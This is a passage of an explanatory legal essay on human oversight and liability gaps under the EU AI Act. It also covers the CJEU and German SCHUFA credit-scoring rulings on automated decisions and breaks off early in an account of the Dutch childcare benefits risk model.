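# Liability gaps and weakened human oversight under the EU AI Act

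## What the AI Act and ordinary risk management require

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It works mostly like product safety law. The more harm an AI system could do, the more its maker has to show before selling it. The Act also requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, meaning that people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop them while they are in use. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), postponed most of the high-risk duties to December 2027 or later.

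A hiring decision shows how the duties divide. A software vendor sells a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. A company buys it and rejects everyone below 60, provided a recruiter confirms each rejection. The recruiter has 300 files to review that afternoon. One applicant took two years off to care for a parent. The model treats the break as missing experience and gives her a 54, and the recruiter confirms the rejection. The questions are who had to prevent the model's mistake, who had to make sure the recruiter could catch it, and who owes the applicant money.

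### The parties and the gap between them

The vendor is the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The company is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives both definitions in full. One organisation can be both, as when a bank builds its own scoring model and runs it, and a deployer can become a provider if it changes a system enough. The recruiter is the overseer, the person assigned to carry out human oversight. Articles 14 and 26, the Act's main rules on oversight, put no duty on the recruiter personally. Whatever they require for the recruiter's benefit is the duty of the vendor or the company.

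A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is to be intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common business uses to the Act's categories and finds both CV screening and creditworthiness checks on that list. The second, which depends on product law, is to serve as a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device. The Omnibus narrowed the second route by excluding systems that serve only purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A provider can also argue that its system poses no significant risk despite falling under a listed use, but not if the system profiles people, as a CV ranker does.

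The applicant's question about money falls mostly outside the AI Act. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. The Act leaves compensation to other law and provides for fines, which go to public funds rather than to the person harmed.

A liability gap exists when a harmed person cannot in practice obtain compensation. The applicant could face one for several reasons. There may be no rule that covers the loss of a chance at a job. If there is one, she may be unable to prove her case because she lacks the model's scoring logic and the record of the recruiter's clicks. Even if she can prove that something went wrong, the vendor may blame the cut-off, the company may blame the model, and both may point out that a human approved the result. A gap can exist even when everyone has complied with the AI Act, and a company can pay a large fine without the applicant receiving any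 compensation.

### Article 14: what the provider must build

Article 14 concerns the system itself. Its first paragraph, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a design that lets people "effectively" oversee the system during use, with suitable interface tools. The word "effectively" is important because a screen with a score and a confirm button allows some oversight, but a recruiter who sees only the number 54 has no basis for disagreeing with it.

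Under the second paragraph, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The provider should already have dealt with poor data, inaccuracy and bad documentation, so the overseer handles the risks that remain. This is difficult for a person to do, since errors that survive testing are likely to be hard to see. The paragraph covers correct use and also "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines by what people can be expected to do. A recruiter who confirms rejections in batches without opening the files is a fair example, since no manual recommends this but any vendor can foresee it.

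Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and allows two types, which can be used alone or together. The provider can build a measure into the system where that is technically feasible. For example, the hiring tool might hide the score until the recruiter has read the file, or refuse bulk rejections. The provider can also identify a measure before sale and leave the deployer to carry it out, such as having a second person read every tenth file. Much of the trouble over responsibility starts with this second type, because the provider specifies the measure, the deployer has to pay for it, and each can regard it as the other's job.

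The fourth paragraph is the most concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
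4. decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced;
5. intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar.

All five items are abilities, so an overseer who could reverse any decision but never does is consistent with the letter of the paragraph, although that record should make anyone doubt that the oversight is effective. The second item is the weakest because it requires only awareness of a bias. A warning on the login screen might satisfy it, even if the warning doesn't change what anybody does.

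Paragraph 5 is stricter and covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is the only part of Article 14 that sets a number of reviewers and requires them to check separately. A wide exception allows EU or national law to waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

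### Article 26: what the deployer must staff

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. In hiring, a vendor can give the recruiter a good interface, but only the employer, as the deployer, can reduce the recruiter's workload from 300 files to 30.

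Authority is the easiest of these requirements to fake. A recruiter who can reverse a rejection in theory, but must justify each reversal to the manager who bought the tool, has little authority. Support presumably includes time, but the Act sets no minimum time per file, maximum caseload or minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Under paragraph 3, deployers also remain free to organise their own resources. A regulator who thinks that 300 files in an afternoon is too many will have to base that argument on the word "necessary".

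The deployer must also use the system according to the provider's instructions and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The definition of "serious incident" includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a screening tool that discriminates could qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules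 of financial services law.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If the applicant first suspects the software eight months after her rejection, the company may have lawfully deleted the record of the model's score and the recruiter's review time, unless another law required it to keep the data longer.

An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and a deployer whose Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people must inform those people. The applicant should therefore learn that a high-risk system played a part, but Article 26 does not entitle her to the score. If the Act requires a system to be registered in the EU database and a public authority finds that it is missing, the authority may not use it. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect's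 face generally need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority, within 48 hours at the latest, and may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

The provider is responsible for making the system one that a competent person could oversee, and the deployer is responsible for having such a person in place. A practitioner writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described deployers who read the provider's obligations and treated their own as "the vendor's job". Vendors can be just as tempted to leave oversight to the customer. A line in the manual that reads "customer must ensure human review" hardly identifies an appropriate measure if no realistic customer could staff that review.

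Providers and deployers face the same maximum fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, an annotated copy of the penalty rules, gives €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provider's obligations (which include building the system to comply with Article 14) and of the deployer's duties under Article 26. A company with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises and, since the Omnibus, somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with €20 million in turnover could be fined at most €600,000. Prohibited uses of AI carry fines of up to €35 million or 7%, and misleading a regulator up to €7.5 million or 1%. Each member state decides whether, and how much, its own public authorities can be fined.

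When authorities set the amount of a fine, they must consider what the offender did to mitigate the harm people suffered. This gives a company some reason to compensate the applicant, but it does not give her a legal claim to compensation.

### Article 9: the provider's risk management

Oversight is one control among several, and Article 9 governs how the provider chooses them. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must run a continuous, iterative risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of intended use, estimates and evaluates risks under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds any risks found in data collected after sale, and adopts measures against the risks it has identified.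 It must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand.

Under Article 9(5), the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must also put in place controls for risks it cannot eliminate. It must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. In the hiring example, the design measure would be to stop the model from treating a career break as missing experience, and to test that the change worked. The control might be to automatically flag every file with a break for a full human reading. The information would be a warning to customers that scores are less reliable for people who have been out of work.

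Article 9 itself seems to rank these measures, though this is debatable. Its second item applies to risks "that cannot be eliminated", which makes little sense unless the provider has first tried to eliminate them. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, reads the article as setting no priority. It attributes the ranking to the draft European standard on AI risk management, which puts inherently safe design first, then protective measures, then user information and training. The difference matters little to a provider, since the draft standard and the more natural reading of the law support the same order.

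Article 9 requires that the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls, be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall. The provider first judges what is acceptable. The draft standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability but does not specify acceptable levels of risk. The vendor can decide that a 2% rate of wrongful rejections is tolerable, provided it has a reasoned method for arriving at that number. Article 9 gives the wrongly rejected applicants no formal part in that decision.

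Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. The provider must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer and the likely setting of use, so it cannot assume that recruiters will have unlimited patience. But if an employer halves its review team a year later, the provider can do little about the resulting risk beyond warning against such cuts. Article 9 does not require the employer, or any other deployer, to run its own risk management process, although some deployers, including public bodies, must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

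### What ordinary risk management adds

Deployers who want a method for managing risk usually take one from voluntary standards. ISO 31000 is the international guideline for managing risk of any kind. An organisation following it sets its criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks, and monitors and records the results. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also published in 2023, divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

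The three differ in form and detail, but sound practice is much the same under each. Every risk has a risk owner, a named person who has the authority to manage it and answers for it. The company separates duties, so that the people who build or buy a system are not the only ones who judge it. NIST, for example, recommends regular assessment by independent assessors or by experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The company also tests its controls, including the human ones. In the hiring case, it could add files with known errors to the recruiter's pile and count how many the recruiter corrects. Finally, a manager with the power to refuse accepts the residual risk in writing. ISO/IEC 42001 requires management to approve that acceptance.

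The AI Act requires a provider's quality management system to include an accountability framework for management and staff. For deployers, Article 26 requires people to carry out oversight but does not mention a risk owner. The recruiter may then be the only person named on the decision, and everyone can easily start treating the recruiter as its owner. But the recruiter did not choose the vendor, cannot move the cut-off from 60 to 50 and has no say over the size of the pile. A risk owner could change all three, or would at least have to explain why not.

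A company that follows ISO 31000 can overlook harm to outsiders, because the standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. The draft European standard is based on product safety instead, and its scope clause excludes managing "risk faced by organizations". A company can keep an exemplary register of risks such as fines, lawsuits and bad press, with an owner for each, and still have no one accountable for the harm to a wrongly rejected applicant. To meet the purpose of the AI Act, the register has to include harm to outsiders as a risk in its own right, even where it would cost the company nothing.

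### Why a human check ranks below a design change

Safety engineers ranked controls this way long before AI. They put removing a hazard first, guarding against it next, and relying on people to follow a procedure near the bottom. Unlike a guard rail, a procedure depends on someone who is awake, trained and not in a hurry following it every time.

As a made-up example, suppose the hiring tool's model wrongly rejects 500 qualified people a year and the recruiter catches a share *c* of those mistakes. Then 500 × (1 − *c*) people lose out. With a careful recruiter who catches 60%, that is 200 people. If a heavier workload lowers the share to 20%, it is 400, even though the vendor has changed nothing. If the vendor then repairs the model and halves its errors to 250, the number falls back to 200, even with the overworked recruiter. The repair halves the number of people who lose out whatever share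 the recruiter catches.

The sum treats *c* as independent of the model. This favours the design change, because reviewers may grow less alert as errors become rarer and catch a smaller share of them. It is more dangerous to assume that the human check is independent of the machine. A recruiter who sees the machine's score before the file may be influenced by it, so both can misjudge the same applicants.

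There is still a good case for keeping a recruiter in the process, because designers can remove only the faults they have thought of. A recruiter who reads a letter about a sick parent may notice something that no test plan covered. The law also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, however good its design. But the ranking rules out using the recruiter as a substitute for a repair that the vendor could have made.

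### What applies on 6 December 2026

None of the duties in Articles 9, 14 and 26 applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026. The recitals to the Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explain the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. The operative text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leads to this calendar:

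| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain AI practices; the AI literacy duty (in softer form since 27 July 2026) |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9, 14 and 26 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for high-risk AI in regulated products |
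| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year of full effect. The articles will never apply directly to some products. Cars and aircraft were always covered by separate sector laws, which are to incorporate equivalent requirements on their own schedules, and the Omnibus moved machinery into the same group.

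The high-risk rules apply to a system first sold or put into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals, this test applies to the type and model, and one unit sold or put into service before that date is enough. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to new customers for years without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. The provision covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. On that wording, a private employer using such a tool would have no duty under Article 26 to give its recruiter training, authority or support.

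This creates an incentive to leave faults unrepaired. Suppose the vendor discovers the fault with career breaks in 2028. If the repair is big enough to count as a significant change, making it subjects the product to the whole high-risk regime, which the vendor can avoid by leaving the fault alone. Other law, such as the ban on discrimination in employment, still applies to both companies.

The only duty relevant to overseers that applies today is AI literacy, under Article 4, and it is now weaker. Providers and deployers formerly had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The recitals cite the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones. The Omnibus did not change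 Article 26, so from December 2027 the overseer of a newly marketed hiring tool must still have the competence the task requires. Until then, showing a recruiter a short introductory video may well be enough to comply with the AI Act.

### The unfinished standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to give words like "effectively" and "acceptable" their practical meaning. These standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Once the reference to a standard is published in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

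The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, went out for public comment in May 2026. In the January 2026 working documents that Nannini and colleagues used, human oversight was in the same draft as logging and transparency. By May, oversight had moved to a separate Part 3 of the framework, prEN 18229-3, while Part 1, listed as CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered logging. The German standards institute published Part 3 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

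The table of contents released by DIN is more specific than Article 14 on several points that the law leaves vague. It has clauses on the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and cases in which no human could intervene in real time. It separates continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from review after the fact. It also has clauses on limits to residual risk where the deployer carries out the measures, and on testing for automation bias, which goes well beyond being aware of it. If the final text keeps these clauses and backs them with firm requirements, a vendor will find it harder to present a confirm button as oversight.

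Speeding up the standards may make their first editions worse. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let delayed AI standards skip the formal vote if the public comment stage ends positively, and to deal with the comments in the next version, a measure they called exceptional and temporary. A sound objection to the first edition of any standard that takes this route will therefore improve only the second. The target for completion was the end of 2026, which is tight for an oversight draft that was still collecting comments in October. The process has also been criticised for secrecy. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how these organisations work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

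Both drafts are written mainly for providers. DIN describes the oversight standard as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An employer who wants to know how many files one recruiter can responsibly check is more likely to get an answer from the guidance on Articles 14 and 26 that the Act requires the Commission to write. The Omnibus sets no deadline for that guidance.

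## Credit scores: the SCHUFA ruling on who takes the decision

The AI Act lists both credit scoring and hiring as high-risk, so its oversight rules will eventually cover loan officers as well as recruiters. European courts have already had to decide who is responsible for a credit score under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency.

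### The refused loan

SCHUFA sells businesses a score that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. It puts the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the group did. In the case behind *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

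Hubrig (2026) writes in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that for decades banks sent rejected customers to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA sent them back to the bank. The judgment records only SCHUFA's part in this.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner declined to act, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA had itself taken an automated decision by producing the score. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023.

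### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, put their case and contest the decision.

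Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The word "solely" seems to make both articles easy to avoid. If a bank employee signs every refusal, the bank can argue that a human decided, and the agency can argue that it only supplied a number.

### How a score became a decision

The Wiesbaden court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score. The CJEU applied each condition of Article 22 to SCHUFA's work rather than the bank's.

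The GDPR does not define "decision", but its recitals use the word broadly enough to include a "measure" that evaluates someone. The Court concluded that it could include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The Court readily found that the processing was solely automated, since everyone accepted that SCHUFA was profiling people and the question referred to the Court described an automated calculation. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is low. The Court therefore held that the score significantly affected the applicant and that producing it was itself a decision.

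This reasoning gives the bank employee a small role. The Court looked at whether a machine alone had produced the score, and considered the bank's conduct only to measure the score's effect. An employee who confirms refusals cannot make the score less automated. Her review matters under this test only if the bank departs from the scores often enough that they no longer determine who gets a loan.

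The Court also said there would be a "lacuna in legal protection" if the score counted only as preparation and the bank alone took the decision. SCHUFA would then not need an exception from the ban, and it would not have to provide safeguards or explain the logic behind the score. OQ might have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank generally would not have the information to give one.

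This is the better of the two arguments, because the narrower reading would have let two companies avoid the rule by splitting the work between them. Still, in ordinary speech, a number that a bank is free to ignore is hardly a decision, and it is odd that one company's output should become a decision because of how another company uses it.

SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The most likely exception was paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether it qualified. Boardman concluded in a law firm commentary, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, that the duties under Article 22 fall on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender".

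### How much reliance is "strongly"

The CJEU gave no threshold. It also described the score as playing a "determining role", which is no easier to measure. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the result rested on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about how banks use the score. A court that hears evidence of different practices could reach a different result without contradicting the CJEU.

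A high refusal rate can be ambiguous evidence that a bank relied on the score. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below a bank's cut-off and the bank refuses 970 of them, or 97%. That looks like "almost all cases". But if 900 of the 1,000 earned too little for the loan anyway, the score could have mattered only for the other 100, of whom the bank refused 70. The CJEU's wording points to the 97% figure, but the 70% figure is a better measure of how much the bank relied on the score.

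The test also makes the agency's duties depend on how lenders use its scores, which it does not control. SCHUFA might send the same score to two lenders, one that follows it mechanically and another that barely considers it. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the score is a decision in the first case and probably not in the second. An agency can collect evidence on how each customer uses its scores, or it can treat every score as a decision, which is safer and probably cheaper. A statement in a bank's lending policy that the score is "one factor among several" should count for little if the bank's refusals follow the cut-off.

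### What makes a bank employee's review real

Because the CJEU treated SCHUFA's scoring as the decision, it did not have to say what kind of review by the bank would count as human involvement. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token review is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but their test resembles what Article 26 of the AI Act requires of an overseer.

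Suppose a self-employed applicant scores just below the lender's cut-off. A loan officer who only checks the score against the cut-off and clicks "confirm" has not reviewed her application. Reading her accounts and asking her about a debt she disputes would probably count as a review, provided the officer can approve the loan without risking trouble with a manager.

Many loan officers will fall in between. They read the file carefully and have the power to approve the loan, but they cannot see why the score is low. If the agency has confused the applicant with someone who has the same name, the officer may notice that the score does not fit the accounts, but she cannot find the error. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to interpret its output, and she cannot do that. For its reviews to be real, a bank therefore needs the agency's reasons for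 the score, and its staff need time and independence.

How often officers overrule the score is useful but not conclusive evidence of who takes the decision. An officer who examines every file and independently agrees with the score 97% of the time can produce the same figures as one who never opens a file. To tell them apart, the bank needs a record of what each officer looked at and why she agreed.

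### The explanation owed after Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU returned to credit checks in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, and according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. She wanted to know how the agency had reached its result.

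CK was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Under the ruling, as summarised in Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*, the agency has to explain the procedure and principles it applied but does not have to hand over the algorithm. A formula alone would not have helped CK much. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

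For example, an agency might tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of five months. She can check the five-month figure and dispute it if it is wrong. But the agency chooses which change to report, and the explanation does not show whether it is reasonable to give length of residence so much weight.

The agency can no longer refuse disclosure just by citing a trade secret, as SCHUFA did with OQ. It must disclose the claimed secret to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated* (2025). The court or authority then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This is better than a flat refusal, but few people will go to an authority or a court over a €10 phone contract.

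### The German rulings of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles on 21 October 2026 in four parallel cases against SCHUFA. According to Schebitz (2026) in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, the claimants already had their stored data, the scores sent out over the previous twelve months, the estimated probabilities that they would meet their obligations, and the types of data used, with the default risk for each. They also wanted to know how the figures were calculated.

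The appeal court in Dresden had largely sided with the plaintiffs. According to Hubrig, it had required SCHUFA to disclose almost completely how it weights its criteria. The Federal Court of Justice partly set aside those judgments, and Dresden must now rehear all four cases, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The test is whether a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score, according to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026).

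Hubrig objects that people can now find out how the scoring method works only after they have lost the loan or the flat. The court had some reason for this, since under the CJEU's approach a score that nobody has relied on is not yet an automated decision. Still, while a person can find a wrong entry by asking for her stored data, she cannot learn in advance that an accurate entry counts for far more than it should.

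The court also made the claim easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows closely, courts will presume that the score caused the refusal. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule" and concludes that it reverses the burden of proof. That may be an overstatement, because in German procedure a factual presumption usually fails once the other side shows a serious alternative explanation. Even so, the applicant can now make an initial case without the bank's internal memos. SCHUFA may need those memos instead, to show that the bank refused for another reason.

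These disputes concerned information SCHUFA gave in 2023 about a scoring model it has been replacing since spring 2026. A new provision, paragraph 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November. If it validly authorises scoring, agencies will have the national legal basis that the Wiesbaden court doubted they had.

### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 is unchanged as of 6 December 2026. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, in a data law package that is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI and still under negotiation. The important change to the contract exception would let a company treat a fully automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

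In March 2026, the campaign group EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that national governments had dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22 from their first compromise text. That report may have been premature, because a recital in a June draft from the Council of the EU, which represents those governments, appears to keep the point about contracts (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and negotiations between the two can start only then (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

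At present, a bank with loan officers who could review the applications will struggle to argue that it needs to automate refusals. Under the draft, having those officers would no longer weaken its argument. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention after a refusal, but they would depend more on the quality of that review.

### The same facts under the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk entry for credit scoring excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. Some credit scores may also not come from an AI system. The Act does not cover rules written entirely by people, and a simple points table may come close to that description. SCHUFA's new score uses twelve criteria, according to Hubrig, so SCHUFA might be able to argue that the Act does not cover it.

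If the score comes from an AI system, the agency that develops it and runs it under its own name is the provider. The provider must manage the system's risks, design it for human oversight, document it, build in automatic logging and give deployers instructions that cover its accuracy and how to interpret its output.

The bank's position is less clear. A bank that runs the scoring software itself is a deployer, so it must assign people to oversee it and, because this is credit scoring, assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. But a bank that only receives a score may be buying the output of a system that the agency operates. The agency would then be both provider and deployer, and would have to appoint a competent overseer even though its staff never see the loan application. If the bank feeds the score into its own AI model, it is at least the deployer of that model.

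This uncertainty affects Article 86, the Act's right to an explanation. A person can use it when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so Article 86 could help an applicant whose loan officer did a real review and whose case falls outside Article 22. It applies only where other EU law does not already give her the same right.

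Yet the bank that only receives a score may not be a deployer, and the agency that deploys the system may take no decision beyond the score itself. On a literal reading, neither owes the applicant an explanation under Article 86. The CJEU closed a similar gap under the GDPR, and a court could close this one by reading "deployer" broadly.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, separately requires lenders to provide an explanation and a human review if the consumer asks for them, where a credit check involves automated processing of personal data.

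| Law | Who owes the explanation | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Whoever takes the automated decision, which can be the credit agency | Now, if the contract decision draws strongly on the score |
| Revised Consumer Credit Directive | The lender | Under national rules due to apply from 20 November 2026, if the credit check involves automated processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Probably only once the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |

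Even after December 2027, people scored by a model already in service might still be unable to rely on Article 86, because the exemption for older systems is worded broadly enough to cover that article too.

### Who holds the evidence

The company that owes an explanation may be unable to give one. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), describe automated decisions as chains of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions, often controlled by different organisations. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration and thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

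In a credit case, the agency holds the model version, the weights and the personal data it used, while the bank holds the cut-off, the applicant's income details and any record of what the loan officer did. The main practical achievement of the SCHUFA ruling is to put the duty to explain the score on the agency, which has the information to do so. But the agency cannot explain a cut-off it did not set. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the lender must explain an assessment that may rest on a score whose calculation it cannot explain.

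Suppose a credit agency replaces its model in June. The old model put an applicant's chance of repaying at 95.3%, and the new one puts it at 94.6%. The bank requires 95% and refuses her in July. When she asks for an explanation in October, she has paid off an old debt, and the agency runs her current data through its current model and gets 95.8%. The agency truthfully tells her that her score is good and the bank truthfully tells her that she failed the check, but neither answer explains the refusal. Nobody can reconstruct it unless the agency kept the July data and model version and the bank kept its July cut-off.

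Records can also disappear while a case is under way. SCHUFA argued before the CJEU that OQ's case was moot, partly because it had already erased the disputed score. She had asked SCHUFA to erase some of her data, and under data protection law companies should generally delete data they no longer need. A person who wants both a correction and an explanation should therefore ask for a copy of the evidence first.

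Ordinary risk management would assign a named owner to the risk of wrongly refusing a creditworthy person. Because the agency does not choose the cut-off and the bank does not see the model, both can easily leave that risk out. The bank also has a financial reason to care less about this error, since a wrongful refusal costs it the profit on one loan, while a default can cost it most of the money it lent. The best candidate for risk owner is a manager at the bank who can move the cut-off, change agencies and refuse to buy a score that comes without reasons and a model version.

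## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the childcare benefits scandal, Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, built a risk model, ran it and employed the officials who reviewed the cases it selected. Unlike in the credit cases, there was no separate company to blame, but it was still unclear who within Toeslagen was responsible.

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for formal childcare. Toeslagen pays it in advance and checks much of it later, so parents who received too much have to pay money back. About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit in 2020.

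### How the model selected families

Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen ran its draft childcare and housing benefit decisions through the model before making payments. The model scored each one between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. According to the Ministerie van Financiën (2021), the Dutch finance ministry, the average score was 0.05 and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications by hand as staffing allowed. A family with a new application received nothing until the review was over, which sometimes took months. A family already receiving the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

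Staff had trained the model on applications that officials had earlier judged correct or incorrect. It weighed several dozen indicators, including income, benefit debts, the number of children and the distance between home and nursery. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Toeslagen included it partly because a criminal gang had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to collect benefits, and partly because staff thought foreign nationals made more mistakes on the forms. Being foreign raised an applicant's score, though never enough alone to get someone selected. The model counted dual nationals as Dutch if one of their nationalities was Dutch. Officials looked up second nationalities separately, in investigations of organised fraud.

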